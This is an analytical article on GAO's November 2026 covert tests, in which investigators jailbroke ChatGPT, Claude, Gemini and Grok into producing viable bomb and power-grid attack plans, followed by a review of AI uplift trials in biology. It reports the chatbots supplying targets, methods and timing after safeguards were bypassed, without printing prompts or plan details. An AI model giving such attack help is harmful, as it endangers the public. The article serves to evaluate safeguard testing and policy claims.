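# Kevin Walsh's warning that AI agents could speed up attack planning, after GAO's November 2026 report

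## What did GAO test, and what did it find?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the nonpartisan agency that audits and investigates for the US Congress. On 18 November 2026, it released the results of covert tests on four publicly available AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Investigators posed as ordinary users, without the companies' knowledge, and asked each product for help planning an attack in the United States. In under 12 hours, each produced a plan that GAO called viable. Kevin Walsh, who presented the findings, warned that AI lets people with bad intentions act faster and that the risk grows as AI systems come to do more on their own.

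GAO described the tests in *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026, GAO-27-108814), which it addressed to Senator Maggie Hassan on 16 October 2026 and made public on 18 November. Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked for the work as ranking member (the senior minority-party member) of the Joint Economic Committee. She is also the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, according to the Associated Press (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*).

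Hassan asked GAO to describe how people could misuse commercially available AI in ways that worsen national security risks and cause economic harm. That request largely explains why GAO designed its work as a demonstration. Hassan did not ask how likely such misuse is, or how much worse off an attacker would be without AI, and GAO did not set out to measure either.

The test was also unusual work for GAO, which normally reviews how government programmes run. Walsh, GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity audits according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), acknowledged this in a 12-minute video interview that GAO published on the day of the release. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) quotes the interview at length.

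### The terms GAO uses

GAO defines generative AI as technology that can create text, images, audio or video when a user prompts it. A prompt is the question or description the user types in, and the user can add more prompts to refine the result.

GAO tested what it calls platforms. A platform is an AI model together with the company's safeguards, meaning any measures that are supposed to stop harmful use. The model may refuse a request, a filter may remove an answer, or the company may suspend the user's account. GAO tested each platform as a member of the public would use it. So when a harmful answer reached the investigators, every safeguard had let it through, but the result does not show which one was weak.

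In a separate paper on the malicious use of generative AI, GAO treats a broad range of content as harmful, including advice on building weapons, help with crimes such as cyberattacks, encouragement of self-harm, and deepfakes. The covert tests dealt only with physical attacks.

An AI agent differs from a chatbot that answers questions. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment from the same month as the release, describes agents as systems that create content and can also operate autonomously, completing complex tasks and making decisions as conditions change. Autonomy here means how much of a task the system can finish without a person directing or approving each step. According to GAO, investigators in the covert tests submitted prompts and received information, so a person would still have had to act on the plan. The tests are therefore evidence about AI as a planning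 assistant, and the part of Walsh's warning about agents needs other support.

### How GAO set up the tests

GAO conducted the audit from December 2025 to October 2026 and ran the tests in spring 2026. It chose two scenarios based on discussions with experts. In one, a malicious user wants to build an improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb, and cause mass casualties. In the other, the user wants to attack the electrical grid and cause economic harm. These match the two parts of Hassan's request, national security and the economy.

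GAO next used usage statistics to select the four most-used generative AI platforms as of April 2026: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and SpaceXAI's Grok. Choosing by popularity makes sense if the worry is what an ordinary person can access, but the results don't cover less popular products, including AI models that anyone can download and run without a company watching the account.

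GAO then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and randomly labeled the platforms A to D. Investigators ran the test once per platform, ABC News reported. Afterward, GAO worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans it could safely check, and checked those. It also interviewed officials from the four companies, whose written comments appear at the back of the report.

Random assignment prevented the investigators from giving each product the scenario it was most likely to fail, whether on purpose or without noticing. In a larger experiment, it would also even out the differences between groups, so that one could compare bomb scenarios with grid scenarios or one product with another. But each platform was tested only once, so the result for Platform A could reflect the product, the scenario, or the way that particular conversation went, and the test can't separate them.

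The letters keep the public from knowing which product gave which plan. GAO also withheld its prompts and the technical content of the answers, and it redacted or altered the plans it printed as illustrations. These omissions are hard to object to, since a complete account would itself be a set of instructions, but they prevent outside researchers from repeating the tests. They also leave readers with little to go on when judging whether a company's objections are fair. Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings.

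### What the platforms produced

All four runs ended with information that, in GAO's judgement, somebody could use to perform an attack. GAO's public summary breaks the results down like this:

| Platform | Method in the plan | Location in the plan | Timing in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | IED in a vehicle | A specific hotel in a major US city | Exact date and time |
| B | IED in a vehicle | A specific convention center in a major US city | Exact date and time |
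| C | Drone attack on the electrical grid | Specific substations in a major US city | None |
| D | Firearms attack on the electrical grid | Specific substations in a major US city | A season of the year |

The two bomb plans were more definite than the two grid plans about when to act. A bomb meant to kill many people depends on a crowd being present at a given hour, but a substation is always there, so a plan for the grid may need less of a timetable. The difference may have nothing to do with how readily the products complied or how capable they were.

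Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours, but the summary doesn't give a separate time for each. GAO adds that the time could vary for many reasons, including the topic and the user's experience. The agency also acknowledges that the information was not new. It says the platforms assembled the information within hours, when the same job might otherwise take weeks or months, but that comparison needs its own evidence.

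In every run, GAO's prompts triggered at least one safeguard, and the platform denied a request, removed information, or suspended the account. The investigators still got past the safeguards every time, using techniques that GAO describes as common. This should not have surprised the industry. GAO's report cites a June 2026 statement by Anthropic that every safeguard in use is vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are ways around an AI system's restrictions.

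FedScoop reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. By the company's count, about a third drew harmless answers, another third drew refusals, and the rest drew answers that steered the user towards something less harmful. Those categories cover roughly all the prompts, so if the count is right, the answers GAO was seeking must have been either a small remainder or scattered among answers that looked harmless individually.

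So a company that scores its safeguards prompt by prompt could look at this record and see a system that mostly worked. GAO scored by the run, asking whether the investigator had a plan at the end of it, and by that measure the safeguards failed four times out of four. Both counts can be correct. For someone worried about an attack, the second is the more relevant, because an attacker who has a usable plan loses nothing by having collected a hundred refusals on the way. (The refusals do have some value if they lead the company to notice the user and close the account for good, and GAO lists account suspension among the responses it met. It still got its plans.)

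Press accounts disagree with GAO on a few of these points. FedScoop says two platforms proposed drone attacks on the grid, but GAO lists one drone attack and one attack with firearms. The opening of ABC News's story implies that all the platforms produced bomb plans, though the story later correctly describes two bomb plans and two grid plans. ABC also dates the random assignment to "last April", while GAO dates the tests only to spring 2026 and gives April as the date of its usage ranking. None of these discrepancies changes the finding, but GAO's report is the better source for the details.

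GAO's investigators came up with the idea of the attacks, supplied the purpose, kept asking after the chatbots refused, and worked around the restrictions. The chatbots supplied the method, the place and, in three cases, the time. Some headlines suggest that the chatbots came up with the attacks themselves. *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives a careful account, but its title could leave that impression.

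### How GAO checked that the plans were viable

A chatbot can produce a plan that sounds confident but is nonsense, so the finding depends heavily on how GAO checked the information. GAO says it used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to verify that the information was viable.

The experts who reviewed the bomb plans included the commander of a major metropolitan fire department's bomb squad, ABC News reported. Walsh said GAO found people who knew the subject and asked them to review the results. They confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect. Investigators also visited sites to compare the plans with actual conditions there.

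The visits and checks turned up mistakes. One platform's map had roads in the wrong places, and in another case investigators found high walls that would have made the targets hard to see. Such errors are to be expected from a system that assembles a picture of a place from text and images, and they are evidence that the plans were not ready to use as they stood. It is harder to say how much these errors matter, because a person who went to look at the place, as the investigators did, would have noticed the walls and could have changed the plan. A novice might have no way to spot a mistake in a bomb's design, however, and on that question GAO relied on the experts.

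GAO called a plan "viable" if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions" in it, according to the definition Lichtenberg quotes. GAO did not test every step, because the last step in each plan is an attack. It had agreed with its experts beforehand on which parts were safe to validate. For the remaining parts, viability is an informed judgement by people with relevant experience.

The definition also does not specify how skilled the person is, which affects what counts as "likely." Somebody with military training and money could carry out actions that a nervous teenager could not. Elsewhere in the report, GAO writes that generative AI empowers less-skilled people by filling gaps in their knowledge. That may well be true, but GAO did not test it in these four runs. Its investigators wrote the prompts, and experts judged the output. Nobody tested whether beginners could use the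 plans, for instance with harmless substitutes for the dangerous parts.

GAO's own phrases also vary in strength. In the first sentence of its findings, GAO refers to "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor", a low standard that even a road atlas could meet. The results table uses a higher standard, whether GAO could verify that the information was sufficient to plan and execute an attack. Even that standard covers only information. An attacker also needs materials, some competence with them, and the will to go through with it, and has to avoid being caught. A plot can fail at any of those points even if the information is good.

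GAO's verification still has value. An experienced bomb squad commander is about as good a judge as one could find of whether a described device would explode, and visiting a site is better than looking at a map. GAO established that competent people who examined the plans carefully thought they would probably work for the most part.

### What four successes out of four can and cannot show

GAO found four cases in which safeguards failed to stop an AI product from helping to plan an attack, two of them involving mass-casualty attacks. Each case involved a different company's product, so the problem isn't limited to one firm. A single counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the safeguards reliably prevent help with planning a mass-casualty attack, so the small number of runs doesn't weaken that conclusion. The general point also doesn't depend on trusting GAO over the industry, since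 Anthropic conceded in its reply, as Mascaro reported, that someone persistent enough can get harmful answers from an AI product.

Four runs are too few to show much about how often this would happen, and Walsh told reporters that the tests were not "a statistically significant sample". If every run had the same chance *p* of ending in a viable plan, independently of the others, the probability of four successes in a row would be *p*⁴. The usual 95% confidence interval extends down to the value of *p* at which that probability is 2.5%. Solving *p*⁴ = 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 0.40, so four out of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 100%.

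Even that overstates what can be learned from the runs, because they involved four different products and two different tasks, so there was no single *p* to estimate. GAO has only one run for each product. The same arithmetic for one success in one attempt gives an interval from 2.5% to 100%, which leaves us knowing little about the rate except that it is above zero.

Even if GAO had repeated the test many times, it would have learned only how often its own testers succeed, and the success rate depends on who is trying. The testers were professional investigators who had about a working day for each platform, knew some common ways around the safeguards, and had no fear of arrest. Many real users who want to hurt people would be less skilled, but a few would be far more patient, so their success rate could be higher or lower.

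Readers also cannot use the results to rank the products. GAO identified them only by letter, but names would not help much. If one product produced a viable plan in 95% of attempts and another in only 50%, the difference in safety would be large. Yet if each were tested once, both would produce viable plans nearly half the time (0.95 × 0.50 is about 0.48) and look identical. If one of GAO's four runs had produced no viable plan, that would not have shown the product to be safer either, because it might have been given the harder scenario or the result might have been chance. In its comments, Anthropic objected to the comparison between models, and the test design supports that objection on this narrow point.

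GAO's tests also had no comparison group. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better a person does with AI than with other sources, such as a search engine. To measure it, they give similar people the same task, let some use AI and others only the alternatives, and compare the results. GAO showed that an investigator with a chatbot can get a viable plan in under 12 hours, but not how long it would take with a search engine and a library. That might have been three weeks or two days. Since GAO itself acknowledges that the information was already available, the missing comparison probably limits conclusions about danger more than the small sample does.

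The findings are also limited to the scenarios GAO tested, a bomb and the power grid, which it chose on expert advice rather than at random. A platform that helps with explosives might refuse to help with biological weapons, for example, if its maker has put more effort into safeguards there. It might also do worse, and the four runs give no basis for guessing which is more likely.

The products have also changed. OpenAI told ABC News that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT", and Google made the same point about Gemini. All four companies said they had since improved their safeguards. But GAO had no later tests to check those improvements, and newer versions may also be better at planning, so a safeguard that failed would let through a more useful answer. The age of the tests makes it less certain how the current products would perform, but does not show that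 they would do better.

GAO concluded that "in its current state, this technology can potentially be dangerous" and that its misuse is a growing risk to national and economic security. The tests support the first claim, but only for the technology as it stood in spring 2026. They can't show whether the risk is growing, because there was only one round of tests and no earlier round to compare it with.

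## What did Kevin Walsh say about the results?

Kevin Walsh joined GAO in June 2006. He oversees work on AI, the census, satellites and ageing government computer systems, according to GAO's staff profile, *Kevin Walsh*. IT auditors routinely check whether safeguards work as their owners rely on them to, so Walsh is well placed to comment on the companies' safeguards. When he discussed whether a bomb would explode, he was passing on the judgement of GAO's outside experts.

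### The remarks and their occasions

Walsh gave his fullest account in the video interview that GAO published on 18 November 2026, and FedScoop quoted from it the next day. He also spoke to reporters, probably before the release, since ABC News quoted him in a story dated 5:10 a.m. on 18 November. Later that day, Lichtenberg published another remark by Walsh, about the sample size, without saying where Walsh had made it.

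| Walsh's remark | Occasion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "those safeguards didn't work" | Video interview, 18 November | Observed in all four runs |
| The products are "not fully in the control" of their operators | Video interview, 18 November | Inferred from those failures |
| The assistance "will help good guys, and it'll help bad guys" | Video interview, 18 November | General reasoning about useful products |
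| Working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology" | Video interview, 18 November | Inferred; GAO did not measure it |
| The tests are not "a statistically significant sample" | Published 18 November, occasion not given | A fact about the test design |
| The technology "can be dangerous" | To reporters, published 18 November | Inferred from the plans and the experts' review |
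| Misuse is "a growing risk to our nation" | To reporters, published 18 November | A judgement about a trend, and partly a prediction |

### Whether the companies control their products

Each company had safeguards meant to prevent harmful help, but GAO got harmful help from all four products. Walsh inferred that the companies do not fully control what they operate. If he means they can't guarantee how a product will respond to a determined user, he is right, and at least one of them would agree. FedScoop reported that Anthropic told GAO it assumes attackers can beat any one of its safeguards, so it uses several layers to improve the chances of preventing misuse.

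But "not fully" is a weak claim, because hardly any manufacturer fully controls what customers do with its product. It would be more useful to know how much control is missing, which GAO could not find out with one run per product.

The phrase is also easy to misread. In AI safety, "loss of control" usually refers to an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for instance by resisting attempts to shut it down. GAO tested something different. A person steered each chatbot towards answers that its maker did not want it to give. The companies could still change their safeguards the next day or close the investigators' accounts. So the companies failed to control particular answers, but they kept a good deal of control over the products. (The developer of a model that anyone can download and run has much less of that remaining control.)

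### Why a helpful product helps attackers

Walsh's explanation for the failures starts with what the companies sell. "It's an assistive product," he said in the video, and it assists good and bad users alike. He also said that the platforms "want to help the users", meaning that companies train these products to give useful answers because people pay for them.

Together with his remark about motive, this implies that the company has to choose between helping some attackers and turning away many honest people, because its product can't detect which users are asking for a bad reason. This argument assumes that honest people ask the same questions as attackers, which is truer of some questions than others. Engineers, students and worried local officials all have reasons to ask how a power grid fails. But almost nobody has an innocent need for a working car bomb design, so a company can refuse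 everyone who asks for one without knowing their motives. Walsh's explanation therefore fits the two grid plans better than the two bomb plans. In the bomb runs, the safeguards let through material that the companies presumably wanted to keep from every member of the public.

It is also odd to treat these tests as evidence about motive, because the investigators had no wish to hurt anyone. The tests could show whether the products withheld dangerous material, but not whether they could recognise malice.

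GAO's prompts set off at least one safeguard in every run, which is some evidence that the products detected warning signs. The phrase "beyond this technology" is therefore too strong if it means that the products detect nothing, but about right if it means that they cannot reliably identify a user's intent.

Walsh's word "currently" leaves room for improvement, and a better model may well make more use of the clues in a long conversation. But part of the difficulty has little to do with the technology. A novelist and an attacker could type the same sentence, and no model could tell them apart from that sentence alone. A company could learn more about its users by checking their identities or looking at what else they have asked, but that would reduce privacy for all of them, including the great majority who mean no harm.

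The more general point, that assistance helps both good and bad users, also applies to maps and telephones. GAO likewise says in its report that people can use generative AI in beneficial and harmful ways. This alone doesn't show whether a product does more harm than good, because that depends on how much each group gains and whether one group's gains offset the other's.

In computer security, generative AI helps defenders as well as attackers. GAO describes defenders using it to find flaws in source code and to go through large amounts of network information quickly. The technology's benefits do less to offset the risk of the attacks in the covert tests. Chatbots may help millions of people do their research faster, but that benefit doesn't protect a hotel from a bombing.

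### Danger now and a growing risk

Walsh first told reporters that the companies had assured GAO that misuse was "an area of concern and ongoing research". He then said that the technology can be dangerous "in its current state" and that its misuse is a growing risk. He was stating the agency's position rather than a personal opinion, since he introduced this with "we conclude" and closely followed the wording of the report's conclusion. He left out "potentially" from GAO's phrase "can potentially be dangerous", but this changes the meaning little because "can" already makes the statement cautious.

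A single round of tests can't show that the risk is "growing", and a second round with the same yes-or-no score couldn't either. GAO got a viable plan in all four runs, so a later round could only show that the risk had stayed the same or fallen. To detect an increase, GAO would need a measure that is not already at its limit, such as the number of prompts an investigator needs, the hours taken, or how little the user has to know beforehand.

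The trend also depends on the products' capabilities and safeguards, which are both changing. More capable products could give an attacker better plans, while better safeguards could make those plans harder to get. If the companies' improvements since the tests have worked, typical users might now pose less risk even as very persistent ones pose more. Walsh's statement is a reasonable judgement about where the technology is heading, but his tests are not the evidence for it.

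### The claims about speed and agents

None of the remarks in the table is about speed or mentions AI agents. Both claims appear in GAO's written work, and neither was originally a finding of the covert tests.

GAO wrote that advances in generative AI are "enabling malicious actors to pursue nefarious actions faster and more efficiently". This statement appears under the heading "Why GAO Did This Study", so it was a reason for running the tests. GAO reasons that generative AI cuts the time needed for many tasks, including research, and that people planning an attack benefit as everyone else does. That is a sensible inference, since much of planning is research. The only evidence on speed from the tests is how long the platforms took, as GAO did not time the same work done without AI.

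In an earlier short paper on AI agents, GAO described the agents of the time as limited to specific purposes, such as writing software and driving vehicles. GAO expected agents to take on more complex tasks in more fields as they became more autonomous, and it left open the question of how policymakers could prevent misuse.

In its November 2026 technology assessment on cybersecurity, GAO described an emerging trend of attackers using AI agents to carry out several stages of a cyberattack with minimal human input. In one of its examples, from June 2026, attackers used several agents to test malicious code against security products.

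Some observations already support the claim that autonomy adds to the risk of hacking. For bombings and attacks on substations, the claim is still a prediction. Computers can carry out most of a cyberattack, but a physical attack needs someone to obtain objects and put them in place, and an agent that plans well does not remove that work. The prediction could still be right, but only if agents become able to take over the tasks that now hold attackers back and safeguards do not improve fast enough to stop them. Some safeguards failed in the covert tests, which is relevant to the second condition. The tests provide almost no evidence about the first, because a person directed every run.

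### How the investigators reacted

Walsh was matter-of-fact about the results. "We got the nefarious information that we were after," he said in the video. The investigators had set out to get that information, so in one sense the test had worked. Walsh was drier about one company's account of the refusals and harmless answers that some of GAO's prompts received, saying, "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?"

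The investigators' handling of the answers is more informative. They took the plans to experts, and GAO kept what Walsh called the "recipes" out of the report. GAO was evidently unwilling to assume that the plans were harmless. But its caution is weak evidence that the plans were good. An agency that thought a bomb design had only a small chance of working would still be right to withhold it, since publishing it would gain little and might get people killed.

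An investigator's shock or alarm would be even weaker evidence, because how surprising an answer is depends on what the reader already knows. An IT auditor could be disturbed by a passage that a bomb technician would recognise from a manual, and could overlook a detail that the technician found worrying. Alarm can show that the answers were specific and coherent enough for an intelligent outsider to take seriously, which matters if the worry is that AI makes an idle fantasy feel achievable, but it can't show that a device would explode. The experts' reaction deserves more weight because they could compare the plans with things they had seen work and fail.

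### Stronger wording in the report and from Hassan

Walsh's remarks are milder than some of GAO's writing. FedScoop quotes GAO's report as saying that if its investigators had been malicious and had carried out the plans, they "could have caused grave harm to the security and economy of the country". That condition assumes success at the steps where many real plots would fail.

The "Fast Facts" on GAO's web page for the report use even stronger language, stating that the agency's prompts "produced verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm". Investigators produced plans but did not attack anything. The findings on the same page begin more carefully, with "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". The stronger wording is unfortunate because many people will read only the Fast Facts.

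Senator Hassan, who requested the report, made the strongest claim. She said that the threat to public safety "is no longer theoretical" and that, unless Congress acts, a major attack planned with AI is a question of "when — not if". Walsh makes no such forecast in the remarks in the table. Supporting one would require knowing how many people want to carry out a major attack, how many of them fail for lack of a plan, and how many the police would catch anyway, and GAO studied none of this. Walsh's comment about the sample is also a reason not to infer a forecast from his results.

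## How much time does AI save someone planning an attack?

GAO says the platforms turned information that "wasn't new" into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". It measured the time with AI, which was under 12 hours per platform, but did not time anyone working without AI, so "weeks or months" is an estimate.

The estimate is plausible for somebody who starts from nothing, but it may compare two different measures of time. Twelve hours sounds like time spent working, while weeks and months usually mean calendar time, including sleep and hours at a job. An hour every evening for three weeks adds up to 21 hours of work, which is less than twice GAO's upper limit. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. GAO's phrase covers both cases, so the saving could be anywhere from modest to enormous.

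### Searching, selecting, combining and adapting

A person planning something unfamiliar from public sources has to find the sources, decide which to believe, put the facts in a workable order, and adapt the result to a particular place, budget and level of skill. Someone renovating an old house, for example, can find the building rules, the price of timber and the method for moving a wall online, but they are on different pages, some of which are wrong or apply to another country. The owner may read for weeks before having a plan. A chatbot can draft one in a minute and revise it whenever the owner mentions another constraint.

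AI's time savings are most plausible for searching and combining. They are less plausible for selecting, because a novice who can't judge the quality of a web page can't judge an AI's answer either. When GAO's investigators checked the plans from their tests against the actual sites, they found that adapting had sometimes gone wrong. If a plan takes hours to produce but days to check, the comparison should include those days.

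Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, argue that AI models may reduce the time, skill and judgement a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a coherent plan. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Sceptics object that a search engine would have supplied the same facts. GAO partly concedes this, and the objection is serious because AI provides uplift only if it helps more than a search engine would. But a non-expert who has the facts still has to work them into a plan, and AI may make that easier.

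The reply shows that there is labour to save, but not how much, and the amount must vary by subject. Combining the facts is most of the work when they are scattered across a dozen technical documents. But if somebody has already published a synthesis, a search engine will find it, and a chatbot can add little.

### From faster planning to a faster attack

Even a very large saving in planning may not bring an attack much closer, because the practical work remains. Write *p* for the planning time without AI, *r* for the time that everything else takes, and *k* for the number of times faster AI makes the planning. For the project as a whole:

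speed-up = (*p* + *r*) / (*p*/*k* + *r*)

The numbers in the following table are invented. Both projects take 70 days without AI, and AI cuts the planning in each to half a day, which is about GAO's upper limit.

| Planning without AI | Everything else | Total without AI | Total with AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 56 days | 70 days | 56.5 days | 1.24 times |
| 56 days | 14 days | 70 days | 14.5 days | 4.8 times |

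AI makes planning 28 times faster in the upper row and 112 times faster in the lower one. Yet the project that began with two weeks of planning still takes eight weeks. Even instant planning would hardly shorten it further, because the overall speed-up cannot exceed (*p* + *r*)/*r* (Amdahl's law), which is 1.25 for the upper row and 5 for the lower. The overall speed-up therefore depends much more on planning's original share of the project than on the chatbot's speed. GAO's "hours, rather than weeks or months" is a claim about *p* and *k*, and its tests provide no estimate of *r*.

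The formula simplifies by treating *r* as fixed. AI could shorten the practical work by answering questions as problems come up, or lengthen it if the plan contains a mistake that the person discovers only after acting on it. The formula also leaves out people who would have given up without AI. In their case, AI does harm by leading to an attempt that otherwise wouldn't have happened, rather than by speeding up a 70-day project.

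Shorter preparation also gives other people less time to notice. If the chance of discovery were 1% a day (another invented figure), the police or a relative would discover a 70-day project about half the time, a 56.5-day project 43% of the time, and a 14.5-day project 14% of the time. This assumes that the chance is the same every day, which is doubtful. If the practical work attracts more attention than the reading, cutting the reading reduces the risk of discovery by less than these figures imply. Faster planning would still give the attacker less time to reconsider.

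### Trials that compare AI with a search engine

Nearly all trials that measure uplift fix the time and compare the quality of the work, so they provide indirect but fairly strong evidence about speed. If a chatbot cuts weeks of planning to hours, people who use one for an afternoon should produce much better plans than people who use a search engine for the same time.

Gupta and colleagues ran the trial closest to GAO's subject, as a joint project of Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. They had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group used an unreleased AI model, and another used internet search. A third group planned with internet search in a six-hour session, then revised its plans with the AI in a four-hour session. Experts graded the plans without knowing which planners had used AI.

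Gupta and colleagues set a demanding standard for what they called material uplift. Plans made with AI had to beat the others on at least one measure, such as technical accuracy or likelihood of success, by a margin that was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. This had to hold both when people used AI from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met the standard, and the researchers describe them as slightly above it. AI helped people improve the operational side of existing chemical plans, but not the science. The researchers found no material uplift in biology or in the nuclear scenario.

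That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI shrinks weeks of work to hours. If six hours with the AI had been worth several weeks with a search engine, the difference should have been obvious in every field.

The trial may understate the time saved, though. A real effect could be smaller than a tenth of the scale. The scenarios also supplied the target and the weapon, so the people using a search engine didn't have to make the choices that GAO's platforms made for the investigators. And the researchers told the graders not to mark down a plan for using bare bullet points if its author could evidently have filled in the detail with more time. That is sensible for measuring what people are capable of, but it means the grades partly ignored the labour of writing everything out, which a chatbot reduces.

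Another result from the same trial bears on GAO's method. The experts rated the AI's instruction as expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases they assessed, even though the chemical plans did not show material uplift. So experts can be impressed by what an AI provides when people with a search engine would have done about as well. GAO's experts were in a similar position, since they had no plans by people without AI to compare. (After the trial, Amazon added safeguards to its model, and in a retest the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.)

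Earlier trials of attack planning in biology also found little uplift from AI. Gupta and colleagues list two from 2024. A RAND trial with 15 teams found no significant difference in the viability of the plans, and an OpenAI trial with 100 participants found at most mild uplift. The models tested are now very old, so these trials are better evidence about what a search engine can do than about today's AI.

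*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when people worked on hard biology problems at a computer. The 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several AI models from 2025, others had only the internet, and ten alternated between the two conditions. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is higher because it is an odds ratio.

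Zhang and colleagues also recorded people's best answers at intervals. On most tasks, the AI users' scores improved over time, while the scores of those with only the internet barely changed. "Time saved" may be the wrong description for problems like these, since more hours of searching did little to bring people closer to the answer. Several weeks might have helped, because a person can learn a good deal of biology in that time.

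AI gave no advantage on one of the eight sets of problems, where its users scored 53% and the others 58%, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that this explains the result. If they are right, much of the work AI saved on the other tasks was finding the right source, which search engines are supposed to do well. That would weaken the idea that AI saves the most work by combining facts. However, this is only one task, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

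### When people have to do the work by hand

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But it was still unclear whether a novice could use such help to carry out laboratory work, as one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

That trial took place in the summer of 2025 and is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks to complete tasks modelled on producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76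 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

Hong and colleagues also measured time, which makes their trial unusually relevant to GAO's claim. People with AI succeeded at one task, growing cells, about six days earlier than people without it. The researchers found no significant difference in time on any other task or on the core sequence as a whole. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner, but they weren't right about what they needed any more often. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task, but not many more of them reached the end. In the formula, AI seems to have cut some of *p* and left most of *r* unchanged.

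This null result doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from AI. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish, and the researchers sized the trial on similar expectations. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

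One explanation for why people failed is that they lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only through practice and that a chatbot can't easily put into words. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans offered a different one in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* in November 2026, after reviewing the participants' conversations and notebooks. One step involved a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of 60 AI users as having asked for the right materials at that step, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had gone on to use a combination that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

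Many people therefore failed at a step where a good AI should have been able to help, and the AI often gave them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak had argued the month before, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that security should not rely on people's inexperience in the lab, because the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic skills. Together, these arguments make it unwise to treat the 2025 result as a lasting limit, though neither shows that a novice with a current model would succeed.

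*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, compares the laboratory trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That seems to be the best interpretation of the two results for 2025 models. GAO's tests covered only digital work.

### What the developers have found

AI companies run their own uplift trials to decide what safeguards a new model needs. In Anthropic's 2025 trials, people with access to Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group on a biology task, and people with access to the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to the comparison by Gupta and colleagues. These effects are large, but each group had only eight to ten people, and Gupta and colleagues list no significance test for either figure. Zhang and colleagues say the results contributed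 to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safety measures to Opus 4.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with a different outcome. The company gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used a competing model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help with biological weapons.

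The trial had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift directly. Scores could not go below zero, though, so AI clearly did little for the 17 people who scored zero. One Kimi user is more worrying, having scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's combined total. The few novices who do best matter more for public safety than the average novice, and a trial with ten people per group can't show how common such high scorers are.

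The companies' assessments of their strongest models have become more alarming during 2026. In June, Anthropic said its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, puts all three GPT-5.6 models in the company's "High" category for biological and chemical risk. In August, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor working in biology "capabilities they could not find anywhere else".

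If Anthropic is right about Fable 5, the search-engine objection is wrong for some biological tasks, because no amount of searching would provide the same help. GAO, by contrast, found that the information in its tests was already available. The companies are also describing what their models could do with the safeguards off or defeated. Their assessments deserve weight because developers know their own models best, but they can't replace a trial with a control group.

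### From biology to bombs and substations

None of these trials involved a conventional bomb or an attack on the power grid, so applying them to GAO's scenarios takes some guesswork. The gap between planning and doing probably also applies to the two bomb plans, since a novice who follows a plausible but mistaken instruction while building a device may fail or get hurt. But the laboratory tasks involved living cells and took weeks, with many chances to go wrong. Most physical attacks have fewer steps, so the trial by Hong and colleagues may overstate the practical barrier to building a bomb.

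The grid plans are even further from biology. An attack with firearms requires no laboratory and little manufacturing, so planning is a larger share of the project and, by the formula, AI can speed up the whole project more. However, a simple attack also needs less planning. Cutting three days of reading to an afternoon is a large percentage improvement, but it would rarely decide whether the attack takes place.

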